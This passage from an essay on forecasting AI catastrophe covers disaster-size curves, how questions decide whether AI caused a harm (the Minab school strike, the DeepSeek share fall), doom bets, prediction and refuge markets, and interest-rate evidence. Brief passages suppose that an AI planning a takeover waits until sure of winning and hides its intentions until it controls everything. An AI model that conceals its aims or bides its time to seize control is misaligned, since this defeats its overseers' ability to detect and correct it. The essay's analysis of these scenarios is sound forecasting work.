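LEAP's medians imply a similar slope to Manifold's. A tenth of humanity is a little over seven tenfold steps above 50 deaths. Over that distance, the probability falls from 62% to 1% with slow progress, which gives an α of about 0.25, or to 5% with rapid progress, which gives about 0.15. These estimates are rough, since $100 billion of damage also satisfies the smaller question and the 62% wasn't tied to either scenario. Still, both groups think huge AI disasters are far more likely, relative to small ones, than the history of wars would suggest. Either they believe that something about AI makes huge disasters easier, or they are bad at distinguishing small probabilities. Markets with few traders can produce inconsistent prices. In an earlier set of Manifold markets on disasters before 2029, each with fewer than 15 traders, the probability was 56% for at least 10,000 deaths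 and 55% for at least 1,000, even though every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000.

Using a single curve also assumes that disasters of every size come from the same kind of process. That is plausible for accidents and fairly plausible for people using AI as a weapon. A takeover would be different because an AI that can plan, unlike a virus, has reason to wait until it is sure of winning. There would then be few medium-sized disasters on the way. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, saying that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. Yudkowsky thought half a billion deaths with Manifold still there to pay out was a narrow and unlikely case, most likely to come from somebody using a weaker AI to build a pandemic.

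Anyone who believes this has to reject the slope for wars. Suppose someone gives extinction a 6% chance over the next decade. The slope for wars would make an event a tenth as deadly about 40 times as likely, which would give the loss of 10% of humanity a 239% chance. *The curve of AI death* allows that the curve could be "spikier" than usual, but questions whether the arguments for a nearly all-or-nothing curve are strong enough to outweigh the pattern in other disasters. I think the pattern is a sensible starting point for accidents and misuse. It can't settle much about takeover, because putting a takeover on the same curve as car crashes already assumes that it works like a car crash.

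### What makes AI the cause

A real case shows how much depends on the wording. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg later reported, citing officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, that the causes included outdated intelligence and satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Калинин (2026) relayed the findings in *Провал разведки и технологий* and named the AI system as Maven, which the military uses to help choose targets.

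The role of AI is disputed. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) relays a CNN report that the review was delayed, and *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November.

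The most common test of cause is whether the disaster would have happened without AI. The Manifold question on $1 billion of losses uses this test. One of its examples is a strike by AI-led military hardware that its operators did not intend and that would not have happened under manual control. For Minab, the resolver would have to judge whether analysts working without Maven would have chosen the same target. They might have, if the outdated intelligence pointed there. But people who spend hours on a target have more chances to notice that the records are old. It is also unclear whether the strike was "unintended" if the operators meant to hit that building but were wrong about what it was.

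The but-for test has two general weaknesses. First, when two causes would each have been enough alone, neither passes, because removing just one would not have prevented the event. If stale records and blind trust in software would each have led to the strike, the test identifies no cause. Second, the test counts too many things as causes. Some LEAP panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. By 2050, many disasters may be impossible without AI, just as they would be impossible without electricity. To limit this problem, a Metaculus question on extinction requires AI to be substantially involved during the year before the event.

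A malfunction test is much narrower. Metaculus's two malfunction questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and they exclude disasters that people ordered or that came from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. The Minab strike would most likely fail this test, because the reported findings don't describe Maven doing anything unexpected, and relying on it too much sounds like negligence. Manifold's question on rogue AI would exclude the strike on two grounds, because it leaves out deaths from human decisions, such as those in war, and incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them.

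For a question about rogue AI, the second exclusion is a serious flaw. Leading AI companies publish warnings that they could lose control of their systems. If one of them lost control and a million people died, a strict resolver could find that the operators had known about the risk and ignored it. The resolver would then resolve the question as no, even though the event it was written about had happened.

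In Carlini's version, AI is the primary cause when the AI, and not a person, would be legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse counts if an AI designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design, but if an engineer reviewed it and signed it off, the engineer is at fault. By that rule, whoever approved the Minab strike was at fault. The rule is clear, but a signature is enough to clear the AI, however little the person who signed understood. As people approve more AI decisions without checking them, the resulting disasters will still not count as caused primarily by AI.

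The remaining option is to ask whom people blame, so that the resolver doesn't have to work out what happened. The Manifold question on 1,000 deaths requires an official report, or a credible article from a major news organisation, stating that AI was a primary cause and that the cause was not solely human error. The Minab strike killed too few people for that question. With a lower threshold, the answer would depend on how carefully the resolver read. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, blamed AI in its headline, but the findings reported below it listed AI as one of several failures. People also began blaming AI long before the findings came out. In March, Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger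 of semi-autonomous warfare. Blame can be wrong in both directions, since people can find it convenient to blame software for human mistakes, and nobody will blame an AI whose part in a disaster stays hidden.

SB 53 has a looser standard, under which a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. Minab might meet that standard. But according to AGORA's text, the law excludes lawful federal government activity and requires the model to have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. Those limits may be reasonable in a law about companies' duties to the public, but a forecast that uses the same definition will have them too.

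Whether a strike counts can therefore depend on one clause, and this strike killed three times as many people as LEAP's harm event requires. How far to trust the 62% depends on whether panellists would call such a strike AI-driven. The best test depends on the worry. For attacks with AI help, requiring a material contribution from AI is about right, because the worry assumes that people are in charge. For loss of control, the test should be whether the system acted against its operators' wishes, even if they were negligent. Blame is worth measuring only to predict the public reaction.

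### Does a fall in share prices count?

When the Chinese AI model DeepSeek went viral in January 2025, technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value. That is ten times LEAP's damage threshold, and under a carelessly worded question it would have counted as the worst AI disaster in history. The Manifold question excludes a fall in a company's shares because of embarrassing output from its AI, and also a brief market crash that soon reverses. SB 53 is less clear, because it covers loss of intangible property, which includes shares. The DeepSeek fall wouldn't qualify, because the model did none of the dangerous things the law lists, but a share collapse after an AI cyberattack might.

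I would leave share prices out. The DeepSeek fall destroyed no factories or data. Investors changed their minds about which companies would profit, and cheaper AI benefited the people who buy it. When an attack does destroy something, the cost of replacing it and the output lost in the meantime are better measures, and adding the fall in the owner's share price would count the same loss twice.

Lost wages raise a similar problem. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quoted an expert who thought a survey question about AI harm was badly flawed because the answer was already yes. If AI put 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 out of work for a year, the damage would exceed the $1 million the expert had in mind, even if everyone else gained. For 20,000 designers, the lost wages would total $1 billion. Lost wages may well be a real harm, but a question that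 includes them is about automation, and its answer will be yes long before anything most people would call a disaster.

### Who decides

Official statistics are the hardest judge to dispute. LEAP uses the FBI's figures for one question on cybercrime and the Economist Intelligence Unit's index for one on democracy, and neither publisher has a stake in the forecasts. But officials count what they need for their own purposes. The FBI's total includes only the losses that victims report. From January 2027, California must publish yearly figures on critical safety incidents at AI developers. According to AGORA's text of the law, the state will combine and anonymise the reports, and the individual reports are exempt from public records requests. A resolver could therefore learn how many incidents there were but not check any particular one. The law also counts a loss of control as a critical incident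 only if someone dies or is hurt, so a near miss could go unrecorded.

Press reports are faster and cover nearly everything, but they have to be sorted, increasingly by AI. OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) is an entry in a monitor that classifies news stories automatically. The software labelled the American restrictions an "AI Hazard" on the grounds that South Korean companies and institutions could suffer from losing access to the model. Anyone who measured the danger from AI by counting these hazards would therefore have counted a restriction on AI as a danger. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledged that the language models behind its own tracker sometimes invent details and tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow band, which makes it hard to tell large events from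 small ones.

On Manifold the judge is usually the question's author, who knows what the question was for but may not have decided exactly what counts. The author of the Manifold question on $1 billion of losses promised not to bet on it, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A trader asked the author of the eight markets on deaths whether a pandemic would count if it began with a bioweapon that a laboratory had designed using AI. The author had not decided. The answer would depend partly on how far human error explained the outbreak, on the laboratory's safety record and on how much the AI had contributed to making the pathogen infectious and deadly. Those are sensible considerations, but traders had already bet in the million-death market without knowing the answer. Later rulings can also widen a question. In February 2025 the author of the question on $1 billion of losses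 ruled that a disaster counts if a human tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, which many people would call misuse rather than an AI mistake.

A resolution council settles a question by judgment, so it can handle questions that no statistic covers, such as whether AI has become "transformative", and it can recognise a disaster that nobody thought to describe. But forecasters then have to predict the council's opinion, which may differ from the truth. To reduce this risk, the organisers should name the members before anyone forecasts, include people from both sides of the dispute, and have them publish their reasons.

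LEAP has used its own panel in this way, and the results were easy to misread. It asked experts what share of the panel, voting in December 2030, would say that the world most resembled a slow, moderate or rapid scenario for AI progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. A forecaster who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" expects a 23% share, but so does one who sees a 23% chance of a unanimous vote for it and a 77% chance of no votes. The first thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second thinks there is a 23% chance. It is also uncertain who will vote, because the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and FRI planned monthly surveys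 only through 2028.

### The letter and the spirit

Even a clear question with an honest judge can resolve in a way that seems wrong. In the ninth survey, LEAP panellists estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this did not count, because the models were already out and the question covered only restrictions on initial release.

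That is plainly correct by the letter of the question. Whether it is correct in spirit depends on why someone cared about the question. Someone who wanted to know whether a major government would ever step in to keep a powerful model from people would say that this had just happened, years ahead of the median forecast. Someone who wanted to know whether governments would act before the public got hold of a model would not count this order, because it came after the release. That timing fits quite well with the view of panellists who expected a late date, who had argued that governments usually regulate the use of a technology and not its release.

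The next case was harder to resolve. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. This time the limit came at release, but the government requested it rather than ordered it, so the resolver has to decide whether a request that a company would find hard to refuse counts as a restriction.

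Longer criteria would help only with the cases their writer thinks of. It is easier to test a draft on events that have already happened. Before opening a question on AI disasters, its writer could ask people from both sides how they would resolve it for Minab, the DeepSeek crash and the June order. If they disagree about one of these, the writer can reword or split the question. LEAP could have asked separately about restrictions before and after a release, and the order of 12 June would have resolved one question and left the other open.

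## Betting on an outcome after which nobody can collect

Two people who agree on an event and a judge can bet on it, which tends to make them more careful than arguing does. But if a pessimist bets $100 that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and is right, nobody is left to pay or collect. The pessimist can only lose money, so a sensible one would refuse the bet at any odds, whatever they believe about AI.

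### Paying the pessimist first

Having the optimist pay first solves this problem. The pessimist then pays back a larger sum on a fixed date if people are still around. If the world ends before then, the pessimist has at least had the use of the money.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if an AI has taken over and only a few thousand people remain. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, although he would have difficulty collecting. If everyone seems to be alive, the two will treat the world as not having ended, even if someone argues that we live in a simulation or that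 an AI is deceiving us.

Nobody else took Caplan's terms for nine years. Caplan (2026) then announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn had accepted $250 against $500 after inflation, with the same deadline. Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, already had a much larger bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had lost faith in work on existential risk and moved towards animal welfare. Grilo (2024) reported in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that he had sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. Colbourn expected AI that matches humans within five years, and thought it about 90% likely to end in doom.

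### The break-even

Suppose the optimist hands over X and the pessimist owes 2X after T years, in money of constant value. Let r be the real yearly cost of borrowing, used here to measure what it is worth to have money early. X now is then worth X(1 + r)^T at the deadline. If the chance of doom by then is p, the pessimist expects to repay (1 − p) × 2X, and so gains on average when

(1 − p) × 2X < X(1 + r)^T, which is the same as p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2.

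Yudkowsky's bet had about 13 years to run. At a real interest rate of 1%, the formula gives a break-even probability of catastrophe of 43%. At 5.5% it gives about zero, because money doubles in 13 years at that rate. Colbourn's bet with Caplan had about 3.75 years to run, which is too short for interest to matter much unless rates are high.

| Bet | Paid now | Owed if people survive | Deadline | Break-even at r = 2% | Break-even at r = 10% |
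|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 35% | below zero |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | end of 2027 | 46% | 29% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 46% | 29% |

An optimist with the same r breaks even at the same probability. Grilo, the optimist in this bet, calculated that €10,000 would grow by a factor of 1.20 over its term at 5% a year, the past return on global shares after inflation. Grilo therefore had to expect at least 60% of the repayment, which allows for a chance of doom of up to 40%.

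The formula assumes that the pessimist always repays, cares only about expected money, and spends the money before the catastrophe. Each assumption makes the bet look better than it is. Losing €20,000 hurts most people more than gaining €10,000 pleases them, and the pessimist gets no benefit from money left unspent when the catastrophe comes.

Even with all three assumptions, someone who gives a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030 should turn down Caplan's 2026 terms at ordinary interest rates, because the bet requires a probability more than twice as high. A 20% chance is still horrifying, so a refusal doesn't show that the worry is insincere.

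### Objections to the prepaid bet

The economist Scott Sumner, commenting on the 2017 bet, asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to pay back a mortgage if the world ends. This is a very good objection, because doom cancels a bank debt just as it cancels the bet. A pessimist who can borrow at r should therefore compare the two repayments, and p doesn't affect that comparison. The loan is cheaper whenever (1 + r)^T is less than 2, which means any real rate below 5.5% for the 2017 bet and below about 20% for the 2026 bet. The break-even formula shows when the bet is better than doing nothing, which is a much easier test to pass. Caplan said from the start that he saw the 2017 bet as mainly about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

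Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that Colbourn borrow the €10,000, give it to PauseAI, and repay about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to someone without a stable income. The loans available to him were backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest that might rise above 15%, and he could lose the collateral if the lender failed. But even at 15%, a €10,000 debt would grow to only about €16,700 by January 2028, and unlike the €20,000, it would not be adjusted for inflation. Grilo thought a pessimist should borrow from banks until further loans cost as much as the bet, and then take the bet as well.

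Caplan argues, conversely, that people who really expected doom would be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be. The arithmetic supports this for extreme beliefs. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction within a year and can borrow at zero interest. Each $10 borrowed costs $5 in expected repayment, and borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%. But with a 5% yearly chance of doom and a real rate of 4%, the expected cost of repaying $10,000 next year is 1.04 × 0.95 × $10,000 = $9,880. Few people would rearrange their lives for an expected gain of $120 and a 95% chance of having to repay the loan.

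Making the promise to repay 2X believable creates another problem. If the pessimist has to set aside the 2X in advance, they receive X but lose access to twice as much, and if they are right, they never get it back. Someone who wants PauseAI to have more money could simply give it some of the 2X. Colbourn replied that he gave roughly even odds of surviving the next five years and so meant to hold about half his money for the long term anyway, which means locking it up costs him little. That is fair, but it also means the bet works best for a pessimist who is well off and not too sure.

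If no money is set aside, the optimist has to worry about default. A debtor who grows more certain of doom has less reason to save money for repayment, and one commenter thought it would be irrational for such a person to honour the bet rather than spend everything on preventing the catastrophe. Colbourn answered that sacrificing shared trust for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. Another commenter offered to bet if a building secured the debt, but learned that a lawyer had reportedly advised that no court would enforce such a contract. Grilo relied on what he knew of Colbourn and planned on receiving 90% of the possible benefit.

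People may also make these bets for reasons other than their view of the odds. Colbourn said his main purpose was to show how seriously he took the danger, and that money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice as much in 2028. A critic replied that bets made at a loss for publicity, but presented as statements of belief, make all such bets harder to interpret. Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. So Yudkowsky arranged for Caplan to win only if the world survived. He wrote under Caplan's announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds.

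A signed bet shows the minimum probability the pessimist assigns to doom if they are betting for the money, can't borrow more cheaply and intend to pay. Without knowing those things, an observer learns mainly that the pessimist will accept being publicly wrong on a certain date. The bet reveals even less about the optimist. Caplan would profit on average from the 2026 bet even if the chance of doom were 40%, so an observer can't tell from his signature whether he dismisses the risk or is moderately alarmed by it. The sums are also small. A commenter on the 2017 bet mocked the idea of proving one's sincerity about the most serious matters with $100 spread over 13 years.

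We can still learn from the outcome when the forecasts are far apart. Colbourn gave about a 50% chance of never having to repay Grilo, and Grilo gave nearly zero. If people are alive at the end of 2027, that will about double the odds favouring Grilo's forecast over Colbourn's, which is much stronger evidence than most years without a catastrophe provide.

### Bets that somebody can win

Another option is to bet on an event that is extreme enough to matter but would leave both sides alive. Caplan published the terms of one such bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suspected that AI would transform the world economy but had not decided whether for good or ill. He wins $5,000 if, in at least one year by the end of 2044, real world output was plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan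 wins $1,000. Both sums rise with inflation, and since neither side pays in advance, interest hardly matters. Karnofsky gains on average if the chance of such a year is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%.

Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown over such a period. Halving would take a catastrophe, but the wording doesn't require AI to cause it, so Karnofsky could also win because of a nuclear war or a pandemic. A win alone would not show whether the hopeful or the fearful half of the suspicion was right. Extinction would satisfy the terms, but the payment is void if either party dies, so the bet tests explosive growth and smaller catastrophes.

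Caplan judges his own bet. He has promised to count strange production that official statistics might miss, such as unaligned AIs building huge amounts of things in space for their own purposes. Three named people can replace him, in a fixed order. Karnofsky is trusting him a great deal, although "plausible" is a low bar and a judge who ruled dishonestly would damage the reputation that makes others bet with him.

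Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduced a larger bet on the same theme. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 that American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and the investor Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against it, so MacAskill's side breaks even if the probability of such growth is 20%. The bet has a weak version of the extinction problem, because MacAskill's side collects only in a world so rich that the winnings may matter less. Its members should therefore agree to the bet only if they think the probability is somewhat above 20%.

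One small bet addresses the fear of extinction more directly. In 2008, someone who later commented on the 2017 announcement paid Yudkowsky $10 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if an unaligned superintelligence is created and the world survives it. If nobody builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. The bet is therefore mainly about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, the claim on which the worried and relaxed camps now differ most, and has little to do with when it will arrive.

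### What a doom market's price means

A prediction market on extinction has the same problem as a simple bet on it, with no prepayment to fix it. *Probability of AI caused disaster* points out that a "yes" share can never pay out. Traders therefore have a reason to hold "no" whatever they believe. With real money and patient traders, "yes" should be worth almost nothing, even just before the catastrophe.

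Actual prices are well above zero. In June 2026 a Manifold market by James Dillard on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14%, with 814 traders. Someone certain that humanity will survive could buy "no" for 86 cents and collect a dollar in 2100, but few people will bother for a return of about 0.2% a year. Buyers of "yes" can't collect if humanity is wiped out, but they can sell at a profit if opinion moves their way, or they may just want to register a view. Neither side has much reason to correct the other, so the price stays wherever the traders' opinions leave it. A commenter on a list of such markets by Kendiukhov called them "mana-weighted polls", mana being Manifold's play money. Traders with more mana or more enthusiasm have more influence on the price.

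Yudkowsky tried to fix this with a Manifold market on extinction that cancels before the deadline and returns everyone's stake. Traders don't have to survive an extinction to be treated fairly, and they can use any paper profits they make before the market cancels. The price of "yes" should therefore be higher than in a plain market, whose rules hold it down. But traders in the cancelling market profit only by guessing where the price will go next, and no outcome ever pulls it towards the truth, so the price is still a poll result, though it may be a better one than the plain market's.

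A neater market on Kendiukhov's own list is about whether Yudkowsky will ever claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. It can resolve yes while people are still alive to collect, but it measures Yudkowsky's opinion rather than the danger.

### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson looked for something people could buy today that would keep its value until very near the end. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposed tickets to a disaster shelter, perhaps in a mine, with supplies to last for years. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs would occupy it at all times. Each ticket would give its holder one of the amateurs' places for a set period. If disaster looked more likely in a certain year, tickets for that year should cost more.

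Ticket prices would also move with interest rates, incomes and the local economy. Hanson's later version, in the Overcoming Bias post *Compare Refuge, Resort*, corrects for this by pairing each shelter with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection, such as a cheap airport hotel with the shelter dug underneath. Anything that makes people richer or poorer should affect both tickets, so danger is measured by the number of resort tickets needed to buy one shelter ticket. Hanson put the cost of a shelter for 36 people, with supplies for four years, at $2 million, or just under $14,000 per person per year.

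The tickets could also depend on a decision, with one set valid only if a government adopts a certain policy and another only if it doesn't. If a shelter ticket trades for three resort tickets with the policy and five without it, traders think the policy makes disaster less likely. Hanson admitted he had no good way to correct for changes in the local supply of places. A reader objected that the people in power would confiscate the tickets in a real crisis. A shelter's staff might also turn ticket holders away, but Hanson argued that prices would still be informative if there were a substantial chance that the staff would honour tickets and that chance didn't depend much on the policy.

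This scheme is clever for nuclear war or a pandemic, but it suits AI takeover poorly because a shelter is valuable only if it protects the people inside. An AI that could kill everyone on the surface could probably also kill 36 people under an airport hotel, and a buyer who expected that would pay no more for the shelter than for the resort.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that in any market on catastrophic risk, people who overestimate the danger lose a little money every year, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster, and perhaps not even then. The market therefore corrects only overestimates. The paper suggests trading on near misses, such as asteroids that pass inside the Moon's orbit or accidents in biology laboratories, which happen often enough that people who make either error lose money. *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests betting on how people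 will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet on a more ordinary event, a mathematics contest.

### Betting on the policies that might save us

A pessimist can also bet on an event that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. If the moratorium passes, they win money that they expect to live to spend. They lose their stake only if it fails, in which case they thought humanity was probably doomed anyway.

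Suppose someone gives the moratorium a 30% chance of passing, and puts the chance of doom before the bet pays at 10% with it and 60% without it. Their chance of surviving is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%, of which 27 percentage points come from worlds where the moratorium passed. If they would otherwise have kept the stake in savings, only the worlds where they survive matter, and a share that pays $1 if the moratorium passes is worth up to 27/55, or 49 cents, to them. A trader who also gave the moratorium a 30% chance but didn't expect doom would pay only 30 cents, so the higher price a pessimist will pay partly reflects their beliefs about doom.

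This approach is fragile, though. If the pessimist would otherwise have spent the stake before the catastrophe, the share is worth only 27 cents to them, less than the ordinary trader would pay. The price also becomes a worse forecast of the policy, because it reflects both the chance of a moratorium and the chance of living to collect the payout. Buying "yes" also gives anyone who can stop the moratorium from passing a small financial incentive to do so.

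### Interest rates

The financial system as a whole may provide better evidence than a few dozen bettors can. Suppose investors came to believe there was a 10% chance that everyone would die next year. They would have no reason to swap shares for cash or gold, because all three would be worthless if that happened, but they would have a reason to save less and spend more now. If enough people did so, lenders would become scarce and interest rates would rise.

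Chow and colleagues built an argument on this in January 2023. Standard economics ties the real interest rate to impatience and growth:

r = ρ + σg.

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to see it, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ is how strongly people prefer steady spending to spending little now and more later. A constant 2% yearly chance of extinction should raise ρ, and therefore r, by about two percentage points. Explosive growth should raise r far more. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises r from 3% to 31%. People who expect advanced AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich should therefore borrow more and save less.

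The three assumed that the yearly chance of transformative AI would rise from 2% before 2030 to 4% by the 2040s. They gave such an AI a 15% chance of ending the world and an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% a year. With these assumptions, their model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if no such AI was in prospect. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points to real rates, which had never gone above 5% in their data. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were forgoing perhaps a trillion dollars in profit.

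The evidence that people save less when they expect faster growth or an early death is mixed. In a sample of four countries over a few decades, real interest rates tended to be higher before decades of faster growth. The evidence on the effect of danger comes from studies of individuals. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, and a new AIDS therapy in Malawi led people to save more. But a disaster that people expect to survive gives them a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Rates could therefore be low whether investors feared AI-made pandemics or no disaster at all.

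A bigger weakness of the argument, as evidence about catastrophe, is that its model predicts similar interest rates whether or not AI is aligned. Raising the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Low rates may be evidence against transformative AI coming soon, but if it is coming, rates barely help distinguish a very good outcome from extinction. The figures also date from within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so they reflect what investors thought then.

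It is also doubtful that anyone is paid to get this price right. A fund that learns something about a company can buy its shares and profit when others catch up. But a commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion piece by Chow and colleagues, argued that no analyst is paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to spend. Even the richest investor convinced of the danger can't spend enough to move world interest rates, which would take many millions of savers. Shorting government bonds, the trade that Chow and colleagues recommend, pays only if those savers change their minds early enough for the investor to enjoy the profit. Chow and colleagues reply that refusing the trade on these grounds means expecting both a very sudden takeover and a very slow market, and that someone who expects both could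 still gain by borrowing. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a market can react quickly to news about company profits but slowly to a question on which nobody profits by being early.

### The challenge to short the market

For two years, the economist Tyler Cowen has pressed a simpler version, in which people who expect disaster bet on falling share prices. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) listed ten answers that Cowen considers bad, including "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and "Well, I am not buying stocks!" Cowen also argued that share prices show no sign that investors expect doom.

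Cowen's *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes a reply from the science writer Tom Chivers. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea, and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone, which would make the bet pointless. Cowen's answer was to hold shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far out of the money. A put is a right to sell at a fixed price. One set far below today's price is cheap, expires worthless in most years and pays many times its cost in a crash. If the world ends without warning, a person who bought the puts out of savings will not have had to cut their spending to do so.

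This answers Chivers's point about expected returns only if markets crash before the catastrophe, as Cowen thinks they would in most bad scenarios. People who expect an AI to hide its intentions until it controls everything disagree. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), Cowen replied that if prices never fall in advance, years of further events and argument must fail to persuade even a few more investors. He asked why anyone would hold a view so firmly if no coming evidence will convince anyone else. Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) added that people who say nobody will worry in time are already worried themselves.

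That argument works against anyone who expects no warning signs at all, but it assumes that a newly persuaded investor sells. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish: buy Nvidia, take a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buy options that pay if the market soars. These people believe that AI will be hugely powerful and that it might kill everyone, but only the first belief has much effect on what a share is worth. For an investor, Yglesias argues, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Share prices don't distinguish the worried view from optimism, and Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the two aren't easier to tell apart.

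If $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 in a crash, buying them breaks even when the chance of a crash that year is 5%. Someone who expects AI-assisted cyberattacks to wreck the economy within a few years, with the exchanges still open afterwards, may well put the chance higher than that, and Cowen can fairly ask why they don't own any. But the puts are no use to someone who gives extinction a 5% chance each year and expects share prices to rise until it happens.

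## Finding early questions that bear on the long-run risk

Bets and market prices are little help in deciding which of two people is right about AI catastrophe, and neither person can wait for the catastrophe to find out. They can instead look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Hundreds of public questions about AI will resolve by about 2030, but it is hard to tell which of them should change a forecast for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has been trying to measure that since 2022.

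### What an answer is worth

Value of information measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to one question to move their forecast of another. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They think a certain crux has a 25% chance of coming out yes, and that they would put the risk at 32% after a yes and 16% after a no. A yes would move them by 12 points and a no by 4, so the expected shift is

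0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 points.

As with the sabotage tests, a person's possible later forecasts must average to their present one, which limits how much a confident person can expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict themselves by giving more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%.

Counting in points makes such people look immovable, since a sceptic who doubles a forecast from 0.1% to 0.2% has moved by only a tenth of a point. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a logarithmic measure instead. If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes on the crux, then

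VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U)),

where D(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is the average penalty, under a logarithmic scoring rule, for continuing to forecast b when the right forecast is a. The researchers then divide the result by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. On that scale the crux in the example is worth 2.8% of the maximum. A six-point shift sounds large, but it leaves more than 97% of the forecaster's uncertainty in place.

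The inputs are forecasters' own predictions of how they will change their minds. Nobody yet knows how accurate those predictions are. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the same forecasters again as questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they update as they said they would.

### Interviewing for better questions

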